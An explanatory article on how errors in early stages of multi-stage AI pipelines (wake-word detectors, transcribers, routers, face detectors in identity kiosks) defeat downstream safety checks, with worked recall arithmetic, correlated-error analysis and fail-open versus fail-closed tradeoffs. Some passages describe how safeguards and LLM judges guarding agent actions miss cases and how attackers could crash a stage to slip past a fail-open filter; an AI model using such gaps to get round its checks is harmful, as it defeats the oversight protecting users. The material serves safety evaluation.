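# How weak early stages undermine the safety of multi-stage AI systems

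## What a multi-stage AI system is and what its safety checks see

A multi-stage AI system is a series of programs in which the output of one becomes the input of the next. Engineers call the series a pipeline and each part a stage. When a bank opens accounts online, for example, one program may find the face in a customer's photograph, a second may compare it with the passport picture, and a third may look for signs that the photograph shows a living person and not a mask. Voice assistants and software agents work similarly. A stage is upstream of the stages after it and downstream of those before it.

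Some stages are safeguards, meant to catch or block harmful, fraudulent or forbidden cases. The usual measure of a safeguard is its recall, the share of the cases it should catch that it actually catches. A document check that flags 95 of 100 forged passports has a recall of 95 percent. Developers normally measure recall by feeding test cases straight into the safeguard. Once the system is in use, the safeguard's only information about the customer, caller or document is what earlier stages pass on.

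The boundaries between stages depend partly on who is looking. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the example of a content-moderation service, which an outside auditor would count as one component but its operator would count as several. They argue that audits of single components miss the effects that arise when components work together.

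### One spoken message, stage by stage

Suppose a home voice assistant has four stages: a wake-word detector, a transcriber, a text classifier that flags messages from people in crisis, and a language model that answers. The assistant is imaginary, though each part has real counterparts. One night a user says the wake word and then, in tears and with the television on, "I don't want to wake up tomorrow." If everything works, the message takes this course:

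| Stage | Receives | Outputs | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake-word detector | Continuous sound from the microphone | A recording of what follows the wake word | All other sound in the room |
| Transcriber | The recording | The sentence as text | The crying, the pauses, the speaker's apparent age, the television |
| Crisis classifier | The text | The text with a flag: crisis | Its own degree of doubt, if the flag is a plain yes or no |
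| Language model | The text and the flag | A reply with a helpline number, which a speech synthesiser reads out | The user's sentence and the flag |

The wake-word detector rightly discards by far the most input. *AnovaX* (2026) describes a desktop assistant that, while asleep, drops every phrase that doesn't contain "anova" together with "wake up" or one of a few greetings. This rule keeps background conversation from triggering actions, but the sleeping assistant would also ignore "Anova, help me".

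Information lost by the transcriber is harder to notice because a transcript looks complete. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that take speech as input, includes cases where the words are harmless and only the sound signals a risk, such as a child's voice. A child and an adult who both ask how to replace a ceiling light bulb produce the same text. In the crisis example, the words happen to contain the warning. If the user had instead sobbed "I'm fine, goodnight", the classifier would have received text with no sign of distress.

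At the health company Verily, Nelson, Wong and colleagues tested a good stand-in for the classifier (*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, 2025). They gave it 900 simulated messages from people in crisis and 900 ordinary health messages. It missed nine of the crisis messages, a recall of 0.990, and raised seven false alarms.

Some voice products no longer work this way. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes the chained pipeline alongside two newer designs in which a model handles audio directly. It recommends the chain to developers who want to inspect the text between stages, for example to run policy checks before the model responds. A model that handles audio directly may still have a text-based safeguard. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI ran its existing moderation model on transcripts of the user's speech and GPT-4o's replies.

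### Four ways to defeat a safeguard

An earlier stage can defeat a safeguard by dropping the case, distorting it, inventing content, or sending the case down a path without that safeguard. The crisis classifier is as good as before in each of the following versions of the night's events.

The simplest failure is a drop, where an early stage passes nothing on. If the wake-word detector does not respond, perhaps because the user is mumbling, there is no recording or transcript, so later safety checks have nothing to flag. Any filter for irrelevant speech carries the same risk. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) studied a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people that can place emergency calls. They collected utterances that the assistant had failed to match with any function. About 71 percent of the distinct utterances were accidental,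 such as background talk, so the researchers tested classifiers that would suppress them. The classifier with the best balance of errors recognised 90 percent of the utterances meant for the watch. Under the proposed design, the other 10 percent would get no response, not even a request to repeat. The researchers call missed emergencies highly damaging, but their evaluation counts all errors alike, so it does not show how many of the suppressed requests would be emergencies.

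Distortion leaves the message in the pipeline but changes its content. If the transcriber drops "don't" from "I don't want to wake up tomorrow," the classifier rightly marks the resulting text as harmless, and the assistant asks what time to set the alarm. The smartwatch logs contain milder errors. In a question about coffee, the German word for "cups" was transcribed as the word for "buttons". The transcription service also deliberately replaced a swearword with asterisks. Some designs give the speaker a chance to catch such errors. The racing-car assistant in *Talk to Me, Jarvis* (2026) asks its operator to confirm each command before sending it on. Unlike any downstream stage, the operator knows what the original words were.

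A transcriber can also output words that the user never said. Suppose it combines the user's sentence with a line from the television, producing "I don't want to wake up tomorrow, and that was tonight's first sketch." A classifier might reasonably take that for comedy. Schneider and colleagues found the closing words of a medicine advertisement in their logs, recorded as if the wearer had spoken them to the watch. Added material can also cause false alarms. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee writing "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a workplace chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a crisis detector flags the combined text, and the result is a formal report about what was only a moment of stress.

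Routing can bypass the check even when the transcript is perfect. Many requests to a voice assistant are simple enough for a small dedicated program, so a developer may place the crisis classifier only in front of the language model, which handles open-ended conversations. If a router matches "wake up tomorrow" with the alarm function, the request never reaches the classifier, and the assistant replies that it has cancelled tomorrow's alarm. OpenAI warns developers of a similar gap in its software for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. When several agents work in a chain, the input checks run only for the first agent and the output checks only for the one that produces the final output. *AnovaX* also has two execution paths, but both go through the same safety filter.

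### Silent failures and missing outputs

No error message appears on any of these four nights. The assistant gives a normal-sounding reply, or stays quiet as it does for most of the day. This is a silent failure, in which a stage gives a wrong or incomplete output that looks normal, so nothing alerts the later stages.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, examined 150 incident reports from systems with several AI components and classed 51 percent of the incidents as silent. Silent incidents took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In one system, a rebuilt search index began to return irrelevant documents, and the answers stayed bad for eleven days while every automatic health check passed. The figures are rough. About two thirds of the reports came from a dozen open-source projects, and one incident is attributed to a rounding difference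 too small for either programming language involved to represent. The collection also includes only failures that somebody noticed, so it probably understates the share of silent ones.

Sometimes a stage crashes or runs out of time and gives no usable output. Developers decide beforehand whether the system then lets the case through, which is called failing open, or stops it, which is called failing closed. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which covers the filter on AI models sold through its Azure cloud, describes a system that fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without it and returns the ordinary code for success. The only trace is an error entry inside the response, which the customer's own software has to look for. OpenAI's Guardrails software has a similar default. Its *Quickstart* explains that a check that fails to run counts as having found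 nothing. This mode is named "Fail-Safe", although it fails open. Developers who would rather get an error have to switch on "Fail-Secure".

Failing closed can also harm users. An assistant that stops responding whenever its crisis classifier is down gives no help to the people the classifier is meant to protect. It would be better for the assistant to give the helpline number whenever the classifier is down.

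### A recall figure is a conditional claim

The recall of 0.990 in the Verily test means that the classifier will catch about 99 in 100 messages from people in crisis, if the messages resemble those in the test. Each test message was in English and had no conversation before it. Language models wrote the messages to imitate texting, and about nine in ten of the crisis messages stated the risk outright.

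Nelson and colleagues ran OpenAI's general-purpose moderation model on the same messages and got a recall of 0.419. On a second set of 794 messages about suicide and self-harm, the model's recall was 0.882. Part of the gap arises because the first set includes kinds of crisis, such as neglect and psychosis, that not all general-purpose filters cover. Each figure therefore measures the model's recall on one test set, and neither can be taken as its recall in general.

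Tests of whole models show the same dependence. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages that signalled a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86 percent of longer test conversations on those subjects. In OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company's older voice mode scores 0.89 for safe handling of self-harm on recordings from real users and 0.72 on synthetic recordings. Both sets were chosen to be difficult. Providers sometimes acknowledge this dependence. In October 2024 Microsoft's *Content filtering* listed eight languages in which the company had trained and tested its filters, warned that quality in others "might vary", and told customers to do their own testing.

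In a pipeline, the upstream stages determine whether the condition holds. More than half of the Verily messages contain slips in spelling, grammar or punctuation, 46 percent use texting shorthand such as "u", and 13.5 percent include emojis or similar symbols. A transcriber's output has hardly any of these features, but it has errors that people seldom make when they type, such as a missing "don't" or a stray line from the television. So the classifier in the home assistant would be working on a kind of text that its test did not contain.

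That does not show that it would work badly, only that the claim that depends on the failed condition is unsupported. There is some evidence that safe behaviour carries over from text to speech. When OpenAI converted its written safety tests to audio for GPT-4o, the score for avoiding unsafe answers fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. But OpenAI made that audio with a speech synthesiser, so the result is weak evidence of how safely the model would respond to a person crying next to a television.

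The closest thing to a test of the crisis example on real calls used recordings from Lebanon's national suicide-prevention helpline. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that transcribes the calls, removes names, translates the text into English and classifies the risk. The best version found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls in its test and raised false alarms on 6 of the other 42. The translation stage did no visible harm, since the best classifier for the untranslated Arabic found 12 of the 18, though with so few calls the difference could be chance.

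These are good results for hard material, but they too have conditions. Only recordings of five to ten minutes were eligible, and the researchers did not measure how many words the transcriber got wrong. They also removed calls whose translation was incomplete, which excluded 20 of 317 otherwise usable calls, or about 6 percent, from the high-risk task. That was the right decision for a fair comparison between the two languages, but a working helpline cannot remove a caller because the translation is incomplete. Ma and colleagues counted any classifier answer that the software could not read as "no". That is a reasonable way to score a test, but in a live service it would mean that an unreadable answer never raised an alarm.

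The condition applies to the mix of cases as well as their form. Half of the Verily messages came from simulated people in crisis, and 99 percent of the classifier's alarms were correct. Nelson and colleagues project that if only 2 percent of messages came from people in crisis, about 72 percent of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. In the home assistant, the wake-word detector determines this mix. If it lets through more talk from the television, a larger share of the alarms will be false.

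Dropped cases are the hardest to account for because they never enter the classifier's statistics. If the wake-word detector misses one in ten calls for help, the whole assistant can catch at most 90 percent of them, however good the classifier is. The classifier's records would still show 99 percent recall on the messages that reached it.

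## How errors at successive stages combine

The wake-word detector limits the home assistant, and a similar limit applies to any pipeline in which two stages must succeed to catch a harmful case.

### The product rule

Suppose 1,000 harmful cases enter a pipeline. The first stage passes on 900 and drops the other 100. The second stage catches 98 percent of the 900, which is 882. Its conditional recall, meaning its recall on the cases that reached it, is 0.98. System recall, the share of all harmful cases that the whole pipeline catches, is 0.882. In general:

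System recall = first stage's recall × second stage's conditional recall

A two-stage system's recall is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), where A means that the first stage passes on a case that should be caught and B means that the second stage catches it. The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds however the stages are related. Because P(B | A) is at most 1, the system's recall can't exceed the first stage's recall, P(A).

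In this example, a perfect second stage would raise system recall from 0.882 to only 0.90. Raising the first stage's recall to 0.98 would instead give 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.960. This assumes that the second stage does as well on the 80 newly admitted cases as on the rest, and they may well be harder, since the first stage used to miss them. But even if the second stage caught only a quarter of them, system recall would be 0.902, slightly higher than with a perfect second stage and the original first stage.

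The ceiling applies only to cases that the first stage drops. A distorted case still reaches the second stage, which may catch it. For example, a transcriber may garble half a sentence but leave the word "suicide" intact. If the first stage distorted the 100 cases instead of dropping them, and the second stage caught half of those, the system would catch 932 cases in total.

In a longer pipeline, system recall is the product of every stage's conditional recall, so five stages at 0.98 each give a system recall of 0.904. *Probabilistic Modeling of Progressive Filtering* (2016), a mathematical analysis of classifiers arranged in series, shows that adding a classifier never raises recall, whatever the data. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, can rise or fall.

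Real pipelines can lose far more than this. *Operationalizing Linguistic Methods through Prompt-Engineering Skills* (2026) describes a pipeline of five filters that looks for new Chinese words on the web. The pipeline found only 16.77 percent of the words on a reference list. The first filter kept 41.5 percent of the listed words, and the final classifier kept 60.0 percent of those that reached it. Together these two stages caused 83.7 percent of the misses. The published rates imply that the first filter caused about 70 percent of all misses and the final classifier about 13 percent, because most of the listed words had already been lost before the classifier ran. A perfect classifier would raise the pipeline's recall to about 28 percent, while a perfect first filter would raise it to about 40 percent if the additional words passed the later stages at the same rate as the others.

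Search engines are a partial exception. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) points out that a first stage with low recall can still lead to a good final ranking, because there may be many relevant documents and the ranking's score may depend mostly on the top few. This doesn't apply to a check for forged passports, because catching one forgery doesn't make up for missing another.

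### Bounds from separate tests

Often nobody has measured the conditional recall. For example, a company may buy two stages from different suppliers, each with a recall figure from a separate test. If the stages have recalls *a* and *b*, each measured on all harmful cases, system recall lies between max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*).

The upper bound holds because a case has to get through both stages, so the system's success rate can't exceed that of the weaker stage. The lower bound comes from the worst case, in which the two stages miss different cases. One stage misses a share 1 − *a* of the cases and the other misses 1 − *b*, so the pipeline loses the sum of the two shares, which leaves *a* + *b* − 1. If that number is negative, the bound is zero.

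If two stages have recalls of 0.90 and 0.98, system recall must be between 0.88 and 0.90, so the developer hardly needs to know how the stages' errors are related. If the recalls are 0.70 and 0.80, system recall could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70, a range too wide to be of much use.

For longer pipelines, the lower bound is 1 minus the sum of the miss rates. *PASC* (2026), which presents a method for giving multi-stage language systems a joint error guarantee, notes that a guarantee of, say, 90 percent for each stage does not yield 90 percent for the pipeline. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the stages. If a five-stage pipeline may fail on at most 10 percent of cases, each stage may fail on at most 2 percent. This works however the errors are related, but the limits can be stricter than necessary because they don't account for overlapping misses.

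All these bounds hold only if *b* describes the second stage on the kind of input it gets in the pipeline, such as transcripts instead of typed messages. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) likewise warns, in a proof about language models that solve problems in steps, that a success rate averaged over standalone inputs may not hold for inputs produced by earlier steps.

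### Why logged recall can mislead

Records from a working system may not solve this problem, even though they concern real inputs, because the second stage's records include only the cases that the first stage passes on. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 harmful cases are easy to recognise and 300 are hard. The first stage passes on 95 percent of the easy cases and 40 percent of the hard ones. The second stage catches 98 percent of the easy cases it receives and 60 percent of the hard ones.

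| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Passed on by the first stage | 665 | 120 | 785 |
| Caught by the second stage | 652 | 72 | 724 |
| Second stage's catch if it saw every case | 686 | 180 | 866 |

The log covers the 785 cases that reached the second stage, which caught 92.2 percent of them. If the second stage had seen all 1,000 cases, it would have caught 86.6 percent. The system as a whole catches 72.4 percent. The logged figure is the highest because the first stage has removed most of the hard cases, which make up 30 percent of the original cases but only 15 percent of those in the log. The second stage would have caught about 66 percent of the 215 cases that the first stage dropped. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same pattern in medicine, where if two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive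 among patients who tested positive on the first than among those who tested negative.

The 92.2 percent is a valid conditional recall, and multiplying it by the first stage's 78.5 percent gives the correct 72.4 percent. It is misleading only if read as the second stage's recall in general or as the recall of the whole system.

The second stage's logged recall can also fall when the system as a whole improves. If an engineer improves the first stage so that it passes 80 percent of the hard cases, system recall rises from 72.4 to 79.6 percent. The second stage's logged recall falls from 92.2 to 87.9 percent, even though that stage is unchanged. A team that watched only the second stage's logged recall might undo the improvement.

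The example so far assumes that somebody knows which cases were harmful. In practice, companies mostly learn the truth about cases they investigate, and they mostly investigate cases that a stage has flagged. Medical researchers call the resulting error "verification bias", which arises when the patients who get a definitive diagnosis are mainly those who tested positive.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100 patients, of whom 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan therefore caught 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 91 percent. But the 40 biopsied patients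 with normal scans represent all 400. If patients without a biopsy have disease as often as biopsied patients with the same scan result, about 50 patients with normal scans and 67 with abnormal scans have it. The scan would then have caught 67 of 117 cases, or 57 percent.

This correction, known as the Begg and Greenes method, assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how to apply it when the results of several screening tests determine who gets the definitive test, which is closer to how a pipeline works.

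The correction is unreliable when the check of negative results finds few missed cases. In the same example, finding 1 diseased patient among the 40 instead of 2 raises the corrected sensitivity from 77 to 87 percent, and finding none raises it to 100. Cronin and Vickers cite a cervical-cancer study that found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent. One missed case would have cut the figure to 70 percent. The same problem arises when an AI filter misses a few harmful cases among a great many harmless ones. A small random sample of what it let pass (an elusion sample) may well contain no misses and make the filter look perfect.

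### The objection from correlated errors

Stages tend to fail on the same cases, so multiplying their separately measured recalls gives the wrong result. In the example with easy and hard cases, the two stages have recalls of 0.785 and 0.866 on all cases. The product is 0.680, but the system's actual recall is 0.724. The product rule still holds because it uses conditional recall, which already reflects any correlation between stages.

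The direction of the error is predictable too. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a bowel disease in sheep, uses this formula for a procedure that requires two positive results:

Combined sensitivity = sensitivity of test 1 × sensitivity of test 2 + covariance

The covariance is positive if the tests tend to succeed on the same cases. In the example it is 0.044, the difference between 0.724 and 0.680. So when the same cases are hard for both of two stages in series, the simple product underestimates the chance that both succeed. This is probably the usual situation, since most programs have trouble with a mumbled sentence or a blurred photograph.

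Multiplying the sensitivities of two stages can also overestimate their combined sensitivity. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* mentions two tests for the virus that causes COVID-19. A PCR test detects the virus itself, while an antibody test detects a response that can take weeks to develop, by which time the PCR test is likely to be negative. A clinic that required both results to be positive would miss many infected people, more than the product of the two sensitivities would suggest. Manufacturers typically don't report how their tests' errors are related, so the clinic couldn't correct the product from the published figures.

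*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) recommends that analysts without joint data try a range of possible correlations and see how much the result changes. When both tests have been run on the same patients, researchers can publish how many patients got each combination of results. Developers of AI pipelines could do the same for each pair of stages. System recall cannot exceed that of the weaker stage, whatever the correlation.

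### Several checks behind one front end

When checks work side by side, however, correlated misses make them less effective together, because an additional check helps only by catching what the others miss. Suppose three checks each examine the original input, each catches 90 percent of harmful cases, and an alarm from any one of them is enough. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss the same case is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, so their joint recall is 0.999.

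Suppose that all three get their input from one front end, such as a transcriber, which loses 10 percent of the cases. Joint recall falls to 0.90 × 0.999, or about 0.899. One check behind this front end would give 0.81, so the other two help, but adding more checks behind it cannot raise recall above 0.90. Letting one of the three examine the original input would help much more. That check would also catch 90 percent of the cases lost by the front end, for a joint recall of 0.989.

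These figures assume that nothing of a lost case remains in the front end's output and that each check keeps its recall of 0.90 on the cases that get through. The figure of 0.989 also assumes that the check on the original input finds the lost cases no harder than others. This last assumption is optimistic, because speech too faint for the transcriber may be too faint for any other program.

Even the checks themselves may not fail independently. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that decide whether a software agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. Of the 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1 percent of the time, but this happened 5.2 percent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large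 Language Models* (2025) finds that accurate models agree in their errors more than weaker ones do, so better judges won't necessarily be more independent.

A different kind of check did better in Yang's test. A set of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text missed 13.4 percent alone but 1.3 percent when combined with one of the judges, close to the 1.4 percent expected from independent errors. However, the rules' developers had used 300 of the 1,119 test actions for tuning, and on an unfamiliar set of actions the rules missed 53 percent of those they should have blocked. Nobody was trying to evade the checks, and Yang concludes only that the test detected no correlation between rules and judges. All the checks also read the same description of each action, so a false description from a faulty upstream stage could cause rules and judges to fail together.

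Running the same check twice may not catch anything more. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found 9 of 10 cancers. If the errors were independent, two tests together would find 99 percent of cancers, but the second test missed the same patient as the first. Ten cancers are too few to estimate the benefit of repetition precisely. The drawback was clearer, since the second test added 48 false alarms among 1,299 patients without cancer.

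### The cost of failing open or closed

When a stage gives no usable output, the choice between failing open and failing closed determines who is harmed. Suppose a service gets 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its front end fails on 5 percent of the harmful requests and 5 percent of the legitimate ones. The safeguard catches 98 percent of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the legitimate ones.

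| When the front end gives no usable output | Harmful requests let through | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | about 7 | about 94 |
| Fail closed | about 2 | about 589 |

Failing closed stops 5 more harmful requests but also refuses 495 more legitimate ones, or 99 for each harmful request stopped. That tradeoff may be reasonable if a refused customer can try again a minute later, but it would be a bad one if the refusal locked people out of their bank accounts for a week.

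More generally, let *u* be the share of harmful requests for which the front end gives no usable output, and let *c* be the safeguard's conditional recall. A system that fails open catches (1 − *u*) × *c* of the harmful requests, or 93.1 percent in this example. A system that fails closed stops *u* + (1 − *u*) × *c*, or 98.1 percent. Biometric testers use similar formulas to account for photographs and fingerprints that a system can't process.

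The difference grows if attackers can cause the failure, for instance by uploading a file that crashes the program meant to read it. If half of the harmful requests caused the failure, a system that fails open would stop 49 percent of harmful requests, and one that fails closed would stop 99 percent. A low failure rate among ordinary users is therefore not enough to justify failing open.

*Moderation & Guardrailing*, a developer guide from the French AI company Mistral, describes a setting that blocks the request instead. Customers can choose it separately for each check, so an application could fail closed for self-harm and open for requests for financial advice. The error message differs from the one for forbidden content, so customers can count how many refusals come from outages.

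Sending unusable cases to a person avoids both kinds of automatic mistake, provided somebody is there to review them. In the example, reviewers would have to check 500 requests to find 5 harmful ones. How a developer counts these referrals can also change how good a safeguard looks. One judge in Yang's test referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate is 1.4 percent if referrals count as caught and 9.8 percent if they count as missed.

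None of these options helps with silent failures, because the system must detect that an output is missing before it can apply a rule about missing outputs. If a transcriber returns an empty text instead of an error, the safeguard finds nothing harmful in it, and the system lets the request through even though its developer set it to fail closed.

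## Face detection, document checks and liveness in identity verification

An online identity check usually starts with a selfie and a photograph of a document, such as a driving licence. Sometimes the software can't get a usable image of the face from these pictures. Biometric testers call this a failure to acquire and have counted it in their error rates for more than two decades, so identity verification is a good field for studying the effects of a weak early stage.

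### From photograph to decision

A typical product has six stages, although their order varies. The first is capture, when the camera on the customer's phone or a kiosk takes the pictures. A face detector then looks for a face in each picture and marks it with a rectangle. The software usually cuts out this rectangle, turns it upright and shrinks it. According to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), most face recognition programs work on images between 112 and 256 pixels wide, which are too small to show pores or single hairs.

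A quality check rejects pictures that are too dark, blurred or badly angled. A liveness check looks for signs that somebody held a printed photograph, a screen or a mask up to the camera. Active liveness checks require the customer to do something, such as turn their head, while passive ones only analyse the image. Document validation examines the picture of the licence for signs of forgery, for example by comparing the printed name with the data in the barcode. Finally, the matcher turns each face into a list of numbers called a template and computes a similarity score for the two templates. If the score is above a set threshold, the faces count as a match.

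Researchers have studied matching more than any other stage, and under good conditions it hardly ever fails. The National Academies report that the best programs of 2023 found the right person in 99.9 percent of searches of a database of 12 million police mugshots. But mugshots have a standard format, and the person faces a photographer who wants a clear picture. Accuracy falls sharply without those conditions, so the 99.9 percent figure also applies only when they are met.

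Official rules treat the stages separately. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tell federal agencies how to check identities online. They set these limits:

| Stage | Error | Highest permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Declaring two different people a match | 1 in 10,000 |
| Matching | Declaring two pictures of one person a non-match | 1 in 100 |
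| Liveness check | Accepting an impersonation attack | Under 7 percent |
| Document validation | Accepting a forged document | 10 percent |
| Document validation | Rejecting a genuine document | 10 percent |

The two document limits apply only to documents that the software can process, so a licence it cannot read counts as neither kind of error.

### How failed captures change the error rates

Three rates describe what happens when a system compares one person with one document:

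- The failure to acquire rate (FTA) is the share of transactions in which the system can't capture or locate an image of sufficient quality.
- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two samples from the same person that the matcher wrongly declares different.
- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between samples from different people that the matcher wrongly declares the same.

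The FNMR and FMR describe the matcher, and they count only comparisons that take place. Customers and fraudsters deal with the whole system. For them, what matters is the false rejection rate, which is the share of truthful claims that the system denies, and the false acceptance rate, the share of untruthful claims that it accepts. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, give general formulas that also cover searches of large databases. For a single attempt at a one-to-one comparison, they reduce to:

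False rejection rate = FTA + FNMR × (1 − FTA)

False acceptance rate = FMR × (1 − FTA)

A genuine customer is turned away if the capture fails or if the matcher wrongly rejects a successful capture. An impostor gets in only if the capture succeeds and the matcher wrongly accepts it. The first formula is the product rule in another form, because the share of genuine customers who get through is (1 − FTA) × (1 − FNMR).

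Failed captures raise the false rejection rate but lower the false acceptance rate. If a kiosk can't find a face in a quarter of its pictures, it will admit a quarter fewer impostors, assuming their faces are as hard to find as anyone else's. A buyer who looked only at the false acceptance rate would therefore rate the kiosk slightly higher because of its detection failures.

The effect can reverse when the system has to confirm that a person is *not* in a database. A benefits office might search for an applicant's face among existing claimants to stop people claiming twice. Mansfield and Wayman point out that a failed capture may let a false claim through, depending on the operator's policy. Someone already enrolled would have a reason to submit a blurred photograph.

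A stricter quality check also lowers the matcher's error rates and raises the FTA, because it removes the pictures that are hardest to match. Suppose a lenient check gives an FTA of 1 percent and an FNMR of 3 percent, so the system rejects about 4 percent of genuine customers. If a strict check gives an FTA of 5 percent and an FNMR of 1 percent, the matcher looks three times as accurate, but the system rejects about 6 percent of genuine customers.

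Real systems usually allow several attempts. If 20 percent of captures failed at random, only 0.8 percent of customers would fail three times in a row. Retrying works well if the customer blinked or moved, but much less well if the booth's lighting or the customer's skin colour caused the failure, because neither will change between attempts.

### Two kiosks and their face detectors

*Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of two kiosks for processing travellers, both already in limited use. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sponsored the research. The researchers asked 624 volunteers to stand in front of each kiosk, which tried to take one usable picture of the person's face.

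The kiosk the researchers call System A failed to acquire 2 of the 624 volunteers, or 0.32 percent. System B failed to acquire 44, or 7.05 percent. Both systems failed on only one person, so System A had already photographed 43 of the 44 people whom System B could not. Everyone used System A first, so practice should, if anything, have helped System B.

System B failed more often for some groups than for others. It failed to acquire 24 percent of people who wore something on their heads and 5 percent of those who did not. It also failed for 15 percent of people with glasses and 3 percent of those without. The researchers measured each volunteer's skin with a colour meter, and System B failed for 17.7 percent of the darkest-skinned group and for nobody in one lighter-skinned group.

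These traits overlap. Older people, for example, are more likely to wear glasses. Cook and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate the effect of each trait with the others held constant. Skin lightness, head coverings, glasses and age all affected the estimated failure rate. For a person of average age with a bare head and no glasses, that rate ranged from 0.45 percent with the lightest skin in the sample to 8.03 percent with the darkest. Measured skin lightness predicted failures better than volunteers' self-reported race, and the final model did not include race.

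The researchers suspected the face detector. System B's detector came from OpenCV, a free image-processing library whose Python version is downloaded more than half a million times a day. The detector used an older method called a Haar cascade, which searches for patterns of light and dark rectangles, such as eyes that are darker than the cheeks below them. The National Academies call the best-known detector of this type outdated because it has trouble with changes in lighting and with faces that are angled or partly covered.

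To test their suspicion, Cook and colleagues ran three free detectors on two sets of pictures of the same volunteers. One set came from System A. The other consisted of enrolment photographs, similar to those for identity documents, which the researchers had taken before the kiosk test. The second detector came from Dlib, another popular library, and also used an older method. The third was a neural network that runs within OpenCV. A detector failed if it did not return a rectangle containing both eyes, the nose and the mouth. The failure rates for the six combinations were:

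| Pictures | OpenCV Haar cascade | Dlib | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment photographs (624 people) | 0.32% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| System A's pictures (622 people) | 8.36% | 4.02% | 0.00% |

The neural network found every face in System A's pictures, so the pictures contained enough information. The Haar cascade missed 8.36 percent of the same faces, close to System B's 7.05 percent, and its failures were again more common among people with darker skin, glasses or head coverings. This is strong evidence that the detector caused most of System B's failures. The comparison isn't exact, because System B had its own camera and combined the face detector with a separate eye detector. System B's failures also rose with age, but the Haar cascade's failures on System A's pictures didn't, so something else may explain the increase with age.

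On System A's pictures, the Haar cascade's estimated failure rate ranged from 0.28 percent for the lightest skin to 24.34 percent for the darkest. The researchers simulated this combination of pictures and detector, and System B's own range was narrower, from 0.45 to 8.03 percent. The 24.34 percent estimate also has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 15 or 35 percent. The estimated failure rate of Dlib's detector varied less with skin lightness, from 0.32 to 5.91 percent, but it varied widely with height, from close to zero for the shortest volunteer to 23 percent for the tallest, with a standard error of 12 points.

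A matcher can do nothing for a person whose face the detector missed. Assume that the matcher wrongly rejects 1 percent of the genuine pairs it receives. At the two ends of the Haar cascade's range, the false rejection rates are:

Lightest skin: 0.0028 + 0.01 × 0.9972 = 0.0128, or about 1.3 percent

Darkest skin: 0.2434 + 0.01 × 0.7566 = 0.2510, or about 25.1 percent

A perfect matcher would bring the second figure down only to 24.3 percent. Replacing the Haar cascade with the neural network, while keeping the imperfect matcher, would bring it down to near 1 percent. It might not be exactly 1, because the neural network could still have a small failure rate despite having no failures in 622 pictures. A rule of thumb in Mansfield and Wayman puts the upper limit on that rate at 3 divided by the number of independent trials, which is about 0.5 percent here. The limit for any one group of volunteers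 would be higher.

### Why the fault stayed hidden

For the enrolment photographs, volunteers took off glasses and head coverings and faced the camera with a neutral expression in front of a grey background. The Haar cascade missed only 2 of the 624 faces, or about 0.3 percent. A developer who tested it on pictures like these would have seen too few failures to find a pattern. The same people, including those with the darkest skin, appeared in both the enrolment and kiosk pictures, so the failures came from dark skin combined with the way the kiosk took its pictures. Cook and colleagues suspect that the camera's optics were part of the reason.

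The researchers also suggest that earlier tests could have missed the fault because most of the people in them may have had light skin. If nine in ten people in a test had the lightest skin in the sample and one in ten had the darkest, the Haar cascade's average failure rate would be about 2.7 percent. That looks tolerable, but nearly all the failures would be among the people with the darkest skin. Both explanations are guesses about tests that the kiosk's developer may not have run.

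Cook and colleagues did not use System B's own pictures to study its fault. The pictures the kiosk had acquired came disproportionately from people whose faces its detector could find. Comparing detectors on that set would have left out many of the hard cases and made the Haar cascade look better than it is. System A's pictures and the enrolment photographs covered almost everyone, so they didn't have this problem. A second stage's logs can be misleading in the same way as System B's pictures.

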